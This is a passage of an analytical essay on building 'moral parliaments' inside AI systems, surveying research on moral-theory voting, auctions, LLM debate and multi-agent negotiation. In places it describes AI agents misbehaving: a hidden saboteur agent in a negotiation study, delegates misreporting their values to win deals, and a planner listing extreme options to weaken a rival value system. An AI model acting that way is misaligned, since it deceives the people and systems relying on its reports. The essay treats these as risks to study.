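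The largest difference from legislatures may be secrecy. Developers could record every offer the delegates made, instead of inferring trades from unexpected votes years later. They might still miss some exchanges, because delegates that had learned each other's habits could return favours without discussing them. But developers could also rerun the same decisions with trading switched off and compare the results, which historians of the 1930 tariff can't do.

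## Software that combines several moral views in one agent

Nobody seems to have built a complete moral parliament inside an AI. Researchers have built small agents in which moral theories vote, designed a parliament of language models and tested one part of it, and studied models that debate dilemmas or follow two moral outlooks at once. Views can trade across decisions only if giving way on one decision can increase their influence over another, and few of these systems allow that.

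### Moral theories with voting budgets

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each agent moved around a small grid while a runaway trolley headed towards a group of 1 to 10 people. The agent could stand on a switch to divert the trolley, which would then hit one bystander instead. Utilitarianism counted everyone the trolley hit, while deontology, which judges actions by rules, gave much more weight to harm the agent caused.

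| | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Adding up the columns would require a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman instead followed a principle they call proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence, not the size of its numbers. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and the same vote uses up the same amount of it for every theory. The software then multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's credence.

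They call their first method Nash voting. At each step, every theory casts a vote of any size for or against each available action. The software weights the votes by credence, adds them up and carries out the action with the highest total. It then deducts the size of each theory's votes from that theory's budget. If a theory tries to spend more than it has left, the software shrinks its votes to fit, and the theory has no further say until the run ends. The theories learn how to vote by competing with each other in training. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and not to Nash's bargaining rule.)

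Credence scales the votes rather than the budgets. If it scaled the budgets, a designer could change the result by splitting a theory into variants. For example, if each theory's budget equalled its credence and a vote used up the square of its size, utilitarianism, with 60 per cent, could cast a vote of about 0.77 and deontology, with 40 per cent, a vote of about 0.63. If the designer then split deontology into two variants with 20 per cent each, they could together cast about 0.89 and win, even though nobody's moral views had changed.

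### Saving votes for a later decision

When the agent faced a single trolley problem, saving votes had no benefit, so both theories spent all their votes. The theory with more credence always won, whether X was 2 or 10. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw stakes insensitivity.

The agent then faced two trolley problems in a row without a budget refill, and the number of people in the second was revealed only when it began. The theories now tended to spend less on the first problem when few lives were at stake, and the first decision began to depend partly on X.

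A minority theory can win a decision it would otherwise lose by saving its budget for it. Suppose deontology has 60 per cent of the credence, utilitarianism has 40 per cent, and each has a budget of 10 for two decisions. If both spend 5 on each decision, deontology wins both by 3 to 2 after weighting by credence. If utilitarianism saves everything for the second decision, it wins that one by 4 to 3. With ten decisions, even a theory with 10 per cent credence could win one from a majority that spread its budget evenly.

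But deontology, the majority view, can respond by moving 7 of its 10 to the second decision. It then wins that decision by 4.2 to 4 and the first by 1.8 to 0. Utilitarianism could then win the first decision by spending 5 on it. Every plan has a counter-plan, which may be one reason training was often unstable. In a repeated version of a harder trolley problem, Ecoffet and Lehman could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

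A theory that saves votes gets one of the main benefits of trading, which is more influence on the decisions that matter most to it. It needs no partner, so it doesn't depend on anyone's promises. But theories can't transfer their budgets, so a theory can't give another one votes in exchange for support, and no theory can accumulate its rivals' influence. Ecoffet and Lehman warned that a theory might steer the agent into situations that are dire by its rivals' standards to make them use up their budgets, but they didn't test this.

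### Missed compromises

In the harder problem, the switch now sent the trolley towards two people, and the agent could also push a large man onto the tracks to stop the trolley.

| | Push the man | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, the switch is an obvious compromise, but Nash voting essentially never chose it because the theory with more credence could outvote the other and get its favourite option. Compromises occasionally appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without information about their opponent's values. As with Newberry and Ord's pretended lottery, compromise occurred only because the theories lacked some information.

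The second method, variance voting, takes away a theory's freedom to choose its votes. The software estimates how good each action is according to each theory, given how the agent will behave afterwards. It subtracts the theory's average over all the actions, divides by the typical spread of that theory's values, multiplies by credence and adds the results. If X were always 5, and the agent made a single choice among the three options, the votes before weighting would be:

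| | Push the man | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Deontology | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| *Average of the two* | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

The switch would win whenever the credence in utilitarianism was between 25 and 75 per cent. In the experiments, variance voting also chose the switch when the two credences were fairly similar.

Since the spread is an average over many situations, a theory gets more votes when a decision has higher stakes than usual under that theory, without saving or trading any. Once the spreads have settled, the method is a weighted sum, much like maximising expected choiceworthiness with each theory's scale standardised in advance. Ecoffet and Lehman proved that the method never chooses an action if every theory prefers the same alternative to it. They suspect that Nash voting sometimes does.

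Variance voting has its own weakness that an agenda setter could exploit. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the simple trolley problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. It was never the best option under either theory, yet adding it often changed the agent's choice from using the switch to doing nothing. The new option greatly increased the spread of utilitarianism's values, which shrank its votes on the other options. If X were always 5, utilitarianism would need just over 50 per cent of the credence to win without the doomsday option and about 89 per cent with it. An AI's planning component could weaken a value system just by listing options that the value system rates as extremely bad.

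In another experiment, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. Under a standard training method, utilitarianism voted for the lie because its estimates were wrongly based on it also controlling the next step. Deontology then often blocked the push, so the lie helped neither theory. Ecoffet and Lehman largely removed the problem by basing each theory's estimates on what the agent would actually do next. Delegates that make concessions now for the sake of a later decision could also wrongly assume that they will control that decision.

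Later systems have mostly combined theories without budgets or trades. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) puts a voting layer inside a reinforcement-learning agent and tests two voting schemes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a system that plans whole sequences of actions, but it ranks the theories and settles their disagreements through formal arguments. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets credences depend on the situation, for example when a robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two fires. If an AI's parliament worked this way, a promise of future votes would be hard to value, because the delegate making it might have few seats by then.

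### Goals that pay each other for control

The clearest case of trading across decisions inside one agent comes from research on robot planning, where the competing goals are not moral views. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) gives each of two goals a share of a fixed budget. Before every action, the software places a bid for each goal. The goal with the higher bid determines the action, and the amount of that bid moves to the other goal's budget.

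Suppose a robot turns left or right and then enters one of two rooms. Rooms 1 and 2 are on the left, and rooms 3 and 4 are on the right. Goal P is met if the robot reaches room 1, 2 or 4, and goal Q is met if it reaches room 2 or 3, so only room 2 satisfies both. P starts with 0.3 of the budget and Q with 0.7. P bids 0.25 to turn left, while Q bids nothing because it can be met on either side. P wins and pays its bid, leaving it with 0.05. Q then has more than enough to win the choice between rooms 1 and 2, and it picks room 2.

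If Q had outbid P, Q's payment would have raised P's share of the budget above half, enough for P to win the next auction and still reach room 4. Because winners pay losers, neither goal can keep control for long without strengthening its rival. Avni and colleagues can calculate the smallest starting budget that guarantees a goal, whatever the other one does. If the two minimums add up to less than the whole budget, both goals are certain to succeed.

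Rival moral theories often have no equivalent of room 2. The original method also handled only two goals, but *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) extends the mathematics to more.

A newer version drops the payments between goals. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) considers a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each cat's request for food has its own bidder, which bids for control of the robot. Bidding reduces the bidder's own reward, but no other bidder receives what it gives up. Under certain conditions, the bidder with the most to gain from control wins it. These agents did much better than agents trained in the usual way, without separate bidders.

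This works because feeding one cat counts as much as feeding another. If moral theories bid in the same way, a theory with larger numbers could keep winning auctions without strengthening its rivals.

### A parliament that edits answers

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a parliament of language models. The moral version has delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of a generator that writes answers, a modifier that edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the delegate's theory.

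All three generators answer a question, and each answer then passes through the other two delegates' modifiers. In one example, twenty people on a desert island must share a limited supply of food. The virtue ethicist proposes feeding those in need. The deontologist changes this so that everyone gets some food, with priority for the needy. The utilitarian adds that any remaining food should reward productive work. The evaluators score the three edited answers, and the software weights the scores by credence and selects the answer with the highest total.

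Each modifier would learn from rewards for satisfying its own theory and for scoring well with all the evaluators. It would also get a bonus when its version had the highest total score, but only if its own evaluator rated that version highly enough. Without this condition, it might learn to score well overall while neglecting its own theory.

The delegates are supposed to believe that a lottery weighted by votes picks the answer, as in Newberry and Ord's proposal, when in fact the top score wins. This pretence has no clear role here, since the modifiers respond to scores and would learn the actual rule from their bonuses.

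Ecoffet and Lehman point out that an AI that used a real lottery often enough would eventually pick even an option with almost no support. Suppose a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours shutting down the internet forever. If a lottery decided every step and that option were always available, the AI would have about a 63 per cent chance of choosing it within a thousand steps.

Delegates in this design can blend their views within an answer, but they can't trade across questions, so a delegate that gives way on one question gets nothing in return on the next. *Automated Parliaments* suggests testing larger bundles of decisions.

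Ouwerx and his co-authors tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. Their total squared error ranged from 2.98 to 3.78, while models that gave one score for all three theories had errors from 4.60 to 12.23. This comparison favored the evaluators, since a single score can't match three different targets. The evaluators' typical error was still about 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human scores were also inconsistent, with two almost identical questions about breaking a promise receiving 0.8 and 0.6 for virtue ethics.

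No later project seems to have run the full design, but researchers have worked on parts of it. *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 ambiguous scenarios to train language models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists. Models trained this way could make better delegates. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges several models' moral scores and gives more weight to models it estimates to be reliable. This weighting would be risky in a parliament, because a minority delegate that faithfully represented its theory might look unreliable.

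### Groups that drift towards one theory

Delegates might also change their minds when they talk, even if no one offers them a trade. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated alone how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds, tried to agree, and gave their ratings again.

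Discussion made the groups more accepting of direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, raising the odds of a higher rating in these personal dilemmas by about 80 per cent. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The overall change was not significant in dilemmas where the harm was less direct, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

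Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial between people, while other models became more willing to break rules. Their figures for individual models support the second explanation better, because five of the six became more accepting of harming some people to help others and none became significantly more impartial.

The copies had no assigned theories, so delegates firmly instructed to represent one might not drift from it. If they did, the seat count would no longer reflect the AI's credences. A Kantian delegate that adopted the utilitarian view during the debate would have given the utilitarians its votes without getting anything in return. Developers could check for this by having each delegate record its vote before and after the discussion.

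### Who speaks first

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. The models had up to four rounds to agree. In some debates they answered at the same time, and in others they took turns and could see the verdicts already given in that round.

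When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 hardly ever backed down:

| Debate | Verdicts changed by the first-named model | Verdicts changed by the second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1's behaviour reversed when the models took turns. The two models agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict rose about ninefold for each time it had already seen that verdict in the round. Earlier verdicts in the round made almost no difference to Claude's.

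A delegate could therefore win arguments because of its underlying model or its place in the order, even if it had few seats and nothing to trade. Instructing the models to give equal weight to consensus and correctness made all of them change their verdicts more often but did not increase agreement. The simplest precaution would be to use the same model for every delegate and collect their votes at the same time, although the drift that Keshmirian and colleagues found could still occur.

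In simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the values the models cited also rose by 30 to 60 per cent. This convergence may be welcome among advisers, but a delegate that adopts its opponent's reasons may no longer represent its own value system.

### One model with two moral outlooks

An AI can also receive conflicting principles with no delegates to settle the conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave language models two opposed roles in one set of instructions, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs of roles included a strict Kantian and a committed utilitarian, a buyer and a seller, and a conservative and a progressive. Five small and mid-sized models each answered 20 questions per pair, several times and with different wordings.

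The models identified a conflict between the two roles 72 per cent of the time when the researchers asked directly whether the roles were compatible. Only 22 per cent of their replies to ordinary questions stated that there was a conflict. Another 36 per cent mentioned some tension, and 42 per cent mentioned none.

The models took one side in 45 per cent of replies, offered a compromise in 30 per cent and presented the two views separately in 23 per cent. The main AI judge rated 35 per cent of the compromises as closer to one role than the other, and a second judge rated 54 per cent that way.

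Compromise was rarer between utilitarianism and Kantianism, at roughly 16 per cent of replies. Of those compromises, 46 per cent were balanced, 32 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and 22 per cent towards Kantianism. However, the average across all replies for this pair leaned towards Kantianism, so a developer who looked only at the compromises would have got the overall direction wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested single replies, so the two outlooks could not trade concessions across questions. If one model resolves such conflicts internally, developers also have no votes or offers to inspect. The same problem could arise in a parliament if a single model wrote every delegate's speeches and then summarised their deal.

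### No test of repeated moral trading

None of these experiments lets moral theories trade repeatedly over many issues. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, theories could carry influence from one decision to the next, but only across two decisions and without making deals. In Avni and colleagues' auctions, goals can exchange influence indefinitely, but these goals are targets such as destinations rather than moral theories.

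The closest recent tests use separate agents instead of value systems within one AI. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same group of language models plays a series of negotiations and votes on every proposal, so trust from one game can affect the next. In *NomicLaw* (2025), models repeatedly propose and vote on rules. When the groups contained different models, a model returned an earlier supporter's vote only 16 per cent of the time and switched blocs about 39 per cent of the time, a pattern that shows little sign of a permanent majority.

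*LLM Economist* (2025) found a lasting coalition in a simulated society of three workers who elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Developers could look for the same pattern among moral theories by extending Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment from two decisions to several hundred and letting the theories trade for each other's votes.

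## Language-model agents that negotiate and form coalitions

Researchers have tested language models as negotiators far more often than as delegates of moral theories. The agents in these experiments are separate from one another, and most have a table showing how many points each outcome is worth to them. A delegate inside one AI would have to work out the value of each outcome from a moral theory, and it might run on the same model as the other delegates. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a moral parliament, but the points let researchers calculate exactly the gains the agents missed.

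### Deals that leave gains behind

In the most exact test, *Mind or Message?* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues set up 160 negotiations between pairs of agents from two unnamed model families. Each pair negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues and five possible settings for each, giving 3,125 possible deals. Each agent could see only its own points.

The two sides had directly opposed interests on one issue. They cared about two others to different degrees, so each could give way on one in exchange for a gain on the other. They wanted the same thing on a fourth issue, and neither cared much about the fifth.

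The pairs reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, after about six turns. Li and colleagues compared their deals with ones drawn at random from all those that both sides would have accepted:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Pareto-optimal deals | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Deals that missed the shared interest | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Only the difference in joint value is larger than chance would explain. Pareto optimality is a strict standard here, since a deal fails if any of the other 3,124 would be better for one side and no worse for the other. The shared interest is an easier test, yet more than three quarters of the deals failed it, even though both sides would have gained by changing that one issue.

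Unlike Riker and Brams's voters, who traded their way to a Pareto-inferior outcome, these agents reached one by overlooking gains.

Part of the problem was that the agents misjudged what their partners wanted. When Li and colleagues asked a model to read a transcript from one side's position and name the other side's top priority, it was right 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They then had the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own priorities. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time when its priorities matched those of the party it was judging and 51.6 per cent when they were reversed, so it was partly assuming that others shared its preferences. A utilitarian delegate that did the same might offer a Kantian more wellbeing when the Kantian wanted a promise kept. However, only one model was tested as the reader, and others might do better.

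The agents lost 19.5 per cent of the joint value when instructed to be honest about their priorities and 21.6 per cent when free to mislead each other, a difference that could be due to chance.

A moral parliament could avoid some of these losses without better negotiators. If delegates gave their values to a program, it could check all 3,125 deals almost instantly and suggest one that both sides preferred. But the program would need numerical values from every delegate, and a delegate might get a better deal by misreporting them.

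### Weak models or a lack of training

More capable models have the same difficulty. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open models as buyers and sellers. The agents bargained over terms such as price, delivery time and return policy, and wrote private notes on what the other side might want. They usually reached agreement but often missed chances to trade one term for another. The best model, Gemini, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a scale that rewards joint value and speed. Average scores fell by 5.7 points in markets with more buyers, sellers or products, which is discouraging for a parliament with many delegates.

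Training seems to help even a small model negotiate. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (*Iterative Policy Optimization*, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six negotiation games. In each of four rounds, the model held 400 conversations with an untrained copy of itself. The researchers used the results to train a second model to predict how well a conversation would end after any given reply. They then trained the negotiator to write replies with higher predicted scores.

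In one game, two agents divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. Claude Sonnet 4 compared 300 conversations from before training with 300 from after it:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Traded across types of item | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Used what the partner had said | 82.7% | 91.3% |
| Revealed what items were worth to it | 71.3% | 57.0% |
| Took every item of its most valuable type | 49.0% | 61.3% |

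In one example, a trained agent and its partner divided three books, a hat and two balls. The agent valued each book and ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. Its partner valued the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. The agent asked what its partner wanted, then proposed taking the books and one ball. The partner accepted, and each side got 8 points. No other division would have given them more in total.

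The untrained model had also offered to give up the hat for the books and balls, but the agents then lost track of who was to receive what and ended without a deal after 11 turns. In this case, the model could already propose the trade, and training helped it finish the negotiation.

A lack of training therefore explains at least part of the failure, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and games. Jiang and colleagues also rewarded the agent only for its own points, so its higher scores don't show that the pair did better together. Training made the agent less open about its values, and if every delegate learned to conceal what it wanted, shared gains could become harder to find.

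A designer could instead reward delegates for reaching a deal only when no other available deal would be better for everyone, which would not require a common scale. Training agents this way on the games of Li and colleagues would directly test whether the failure can be fixed. The original test is also worth repeating on stronger models, because none of the studies that name their models used the best ones available in late 2026.

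### Five parties and a hidden saboteur

A parliament's delegates would meet repeatedly and could remember how the others had behaved. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, from October 2026, tests how useful such memories are. Five parties play 20 games together, and each game concerns a new project with five issues and four options per issue. The parties take turns proposing a complete package, which the others vote on. A package passes with four of the five votes, including the proposer's.

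One party's secret goal is for every game to end without a deal. To overcome its opposition, the other four must all vote yes, and only seven to ten of the 1,024 packages are good enough for all four. Some of the four hold out for more than their minimum.

After each game, the agents give each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. They carry these scores into the next game but not the transcripts. The main results are for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, here with agents that chose their own criteria for trust:

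| Games that ended in agreement | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Trust scores only | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Trust scores with advice on using them | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores with the same advice | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |

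Memory helped agents identify the saboteur. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase agreement in any version of the experiment. The agents also needed advice on how to use the scores, and even then Gemini did not improve in the games with two hard bargainers.

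Many games failed by a single vote. In about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with two hard bargainers and trust scores, one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected a package that was good enough for all four honest parties. For Grok the figure was up to 48 per cent. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in its written reasoning only 0.8 per cent of the time that its own vote was decisive.

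That is a serious weakness, because a delegate that doesn't notice when its vote is pivotal can block a good deal by accident or trade its vote away for too little. Software could flag votes that are likely to be pivotal, but delegates might then demand more for them.

### When low trust becomes exclusion

Memory also changed which votes the agents tried to win. They designed at most 13 per cent of the examined proposals to pass without the least trusted party when they had no trust scores, and 41 to 52 per cent when they had scores and advice.

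Giving up on a saboteur's vote is sensible, but the agents sometimes distrusted the wrong party. When Gemini scored the others' trustworthiness against a fixed checklist of behaviour, it rated an honest party below the saboteur in about 10 per cent of comparisons. When it voted on a proposal from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer. A Kantian delegate that rejected many packages on principle could look much like a saboteur, and the others might stop making it offers. This could help a majority become permanent even if nobody had planned it.

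The experiment doesn't show whether this happened to any honest party. It reports the honest parties' average gain, which could rise even if one of them lost repeatedly.

Some models instead agreed too easily. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about two thirds of them a party accepted a package that was worse for it than no deal. With reasoning turned on, this happened in about 15 per cent. A delegate that accepts such deals fails to represent its value system, however many seats that system has.

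### Returned votes in mixed and uniform groups

*NomicLaw* (August 2025) looks for signs of blocs among ten open models: three versions of Phi-4, Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 2 and 3, Qwen3, Granite 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. For five rounds, the agents discuss a legal problem about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each round, every agent proposes a rule and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points.

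Mixed groups contained one agent from each model, and uniform groups contained five copies of one model. The expected figures in the table are for agents that choose at random among all the proposals.

| | Mixed groups | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|
| Votes returned to an earlier supporter | 16% | 45% |
| Expected from random voting | 10% | 20% |
| Times an agent joined or left the winning bloc between rounds | 39% | 36% |
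| Remaining rounds an agent spent in the winning bloc after first joining it | 55% | 53% |
| Votes that changed from one round to the next | 72% | 43% |

Agents in uniform groups returned votes more often, even allowing for the groups' smaller size, and changed their votes less. But they were no more loyal to the winning bloc. The small differences in the two rows about blocs mean little because individual agents varied widely.

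These results matter for a designer who wants to run every delegate on the same model so that none has an advantage in debate, because copies of one model may exchange favours more easily. Such copies did not form lasting blocs in *NomicLaw*, but they had only five rounds to do so.

*NomicLaw* measures influence mainly by win rate, the share of rounds in which an agent's proposal gets the most votes. In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. The difference is too large to be luck. Lasting coalitions don't explain it, because the researchers cleared the agents' memories before each of the 24 runs. Voting habits don't explain it either, since Llama 3 voted for itself in 44 per cent of rounds and Gemma 3 in only 3 per cent, but they won equally few rounds.

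A value system could thus keep losing because its delegate runs on a less persuasive model. Developers who saw only the win rates might wrongly conclude that other value systems had formed a bloc against it.

### Flemish coalition talks

Real coalition agreements cover many issues at once. In *Digital Pantheon* (July 2026), Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained versions of Gemma-3 27B on the manifestos of the three parties that formed the real government: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. The agents negotiated over 22 policy topics in four rounds. A version of the N-VA model, instructed to act as a neutral broker, drafted the agreements.

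To measure influence, another model traced each clause in the final text back to the manifestos. A party got 3 points for a clause that was unchanged and 2 for one that the talks had weakened. If a clause merged ideas from several parties, each got 1 point. Clauses with no source in a manifesto, about 29 per cent of the total, earned no points.

| | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence in the simulation |
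|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The smaller parties did better than expected from their share of seats, possibly because the coalition needed all three parties. A majority in the Flemish parliament takes 63 of the 124 seats, and no two of these parties together had more than 54. If influence depended only on being needed, each party would have had a third of it. The simulated shares fall between a third and each party's share of seats.

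However, Van Mulders and colleagues fixed the coalition's membership in advance, so no party could threaten to leave. The broker may have mattered more, since in early tests a broker without party training favoured the moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's voting power. A component that drafts compromises for an AI's delegates could similarly shift influence between them, even if the allocation of seats stayed the same.

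The score also weights every clause equally, so a party that won ten minor clauses but lost the one it cared about most would look successful. It would be a poor measure of the influence of a value system concerned mainly with one prohibition.

The researchers compared the simulated clauses with the real 2019 agreement and found that 9.9 per cent matched fully and 35.9 per cent matched partly. Of the clauses that merged several parties' ideas, 59 per cent matched at least partly, compared with 25 per cent of those that the agents had invented during the talks. Some simulated clauses said the opposite of the real agreement. For example, the simulation made the means test for social housing voluntary, while the real agreement made it compulsory.

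These matches are weak evidence that the bargaining was realistic. The real negotiators started from the same manifestos, so even promises picked at random from them might often match. Gemma may also have seen the real agreement during its original training. And the study didn't calculate the parties' influence on the real agreement, so nobody can tell whether the simulated shares were accurate.

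The study calls merged clauses logrolling, but combining two ideas in one clause is closer to an ordinary compromise. In a logroll, CD&V might have accepted N-VA's housing policy in return for N-VA accepting its policy on schools. The influence score can't detect such an exchange because it records where each clause came from, not what a party gave up for it.

### Consistent agents form steadier coalitions

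Agents may switch sides because they receive better offers or because their choices are erratic. An experiment from April 2026 suggests that erratic choices are an important cause. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions. The agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, one agent could move to another team. The process ended when no agent would move, or after 30 rounds.

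| How the researchers asked agents to choose | Same choice when asked again | Stable teams |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 58.4% |
| Set questions about skills, value and costs | 86% | 73.2% |

Teams became stable more often as the agents' choices became more consistent. Guo and colleagues point out that the choices don't have to be good, since an agent that always makes the same mistake still contributes to stability.

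These teams were meant to solve problems, so their members were not trying to outvote anyone. The test also covered only agents that moved alone, whereas two delegates might leave a coalition together. But if the same pattern holds for voting blocs, more reliable models could form much steadier majorities from the same preferences, so the frequent switching in *NomicLaw* offers little reassurance.

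### The missing experiment

None of these studies lets agents trade votes on separate issues, and none lets them buy votes. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether one bloc could buy control. The four studies in which groups voted or formed coalitions also lack other features of a working parliament:

| | Meetings of the same group | Issues | Binding vote trades | Results for each party |
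|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* | 20 games | Five, in one package | No | Average for honest parties |
| *NomicLaw* | Five rounds | One | No | Win rates |
| Van Mulders and colleagues | Four rounds | 22 topics | No | Shares of influence |
| Guo and colleagues | Up to 30 rounds | One | No | None |

A better experiment would give a fixed group of agents many issues at every meeting, enforce their trades and record each agent's results. It would need to run for much longer than five rounds. If each of ten agents had an even chance of winning each round, independently of the others, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one lost all five. Over 20 rounds, the chance that at least one lost every time would be about one in 100,000, so such a streak would be strong evidence that the agent was being excluded.

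Researchers would also need to determine why an agent kept losing. They could run the same issues without trading, then with trading but no memory of earlier meetings, and then with both trading and memory. If the agent kept losing only in the last version, lasting partnerships would be the likely reason. Rotating the models among the sets of values would show whether an agent lost because of its values or because of the model it ran on.

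A small addition would test whether a bloc can buy control. One agent could promise each of the others a large payment only if their vote is decisive, as in Dal Bó's model, and the researchers could record how many accept.

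## Voting rules that change what trading can do

Under majority rule, a winning pact doesn't need the votes of delegates outside it, so those delegates have nothing to trade, and a delegate seeking votes can ignore almost half of the parliament. A designer can address this by changing the voting rule or restricting trades. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and most reduce one danger while leaving another in place.

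### A lottery that keeps every vote useful

Under proportional chances voting, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so every vote has some value. The example here again uses the three proposals that are each worth 5 to one delegate and −2 to the other two. The figures below are calculated from the rule, not taken from a published result.

Without trading, each proposal gets one vote in three and so has a one-in-three chance of passing. Each delegate's expected payoff is 1/3. If delegates 1 and 2 agree to vote for each other's proposals, each of those two proposals' chance of passing rises to two in three.

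| Pairs that have swapped votes | Delegate 1 | Delegate 2 | Delegate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −1 |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | 7/3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With every swap, each trader gains 1 and the third delegate loses 4/3. Once delegates 1 and 2 have their pact, delegate 1 can gain another 1 by swapping with delegate 3, without breaking its promise to delegate 2. Delegate 2 then has the same reason to swap with delegate 3, and everything passes. Under majority rule, delegate 3's vote was worthless while the pact held.

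Delegates 1 and 2 would still rather have 4/3 each than 1. They could sign a clause forbidding either of them to deal with delegate 3, and the exclusion would last if the parliament's software enforced it. But delegate 3 would lose only 1, instead of the 4 it loses under majority rule. The lottery helps even more when the majority agrees on everything and needs no pact. A bloc with 35 per cent of the votes would then win about 35 per cent of the decisions instead of none.

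Even under the lottery, a series of trades can leave every delegate worse off. If each proposal is worth 3 to its sponsor instead of 5, each swap still benefits both traders, but all three delegates' payoffs fall from −1/3 to −1. In Riker and Brams's example, six trades between pairs of delegates can lower every delegate's payoff from 4/3 to 0.

The lottery does make control more expensive. Without it, Dal Bó's buyer could pay five delegates 0.05 in total to pass a proposal that made each of them lose 10. Under the lottery, each yes vote raises the proposal's chance of passing by a fifth, so the delegate who casts it loses 2 in expectation. To be sure of winning, the buyer must therefore pay the five delegates slightly more than 10 in total. That is about 200 times as much as before, but only about a fifth of the total harm of 50, because each seller ignores the harm its vote does to the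 others.

### Vote markets where power follows votes

Economists have studied a system similar to this lottery, called power sharing, in which each side gets influence in proportion to its votes. The two are equivalent for a delegate that cares only about average results. *Strategic vote trading in power sharing systems* (2017) analyses voters who can buy and sell votes for money without knowing one another's preferences, and finds that trading improves their welfare.

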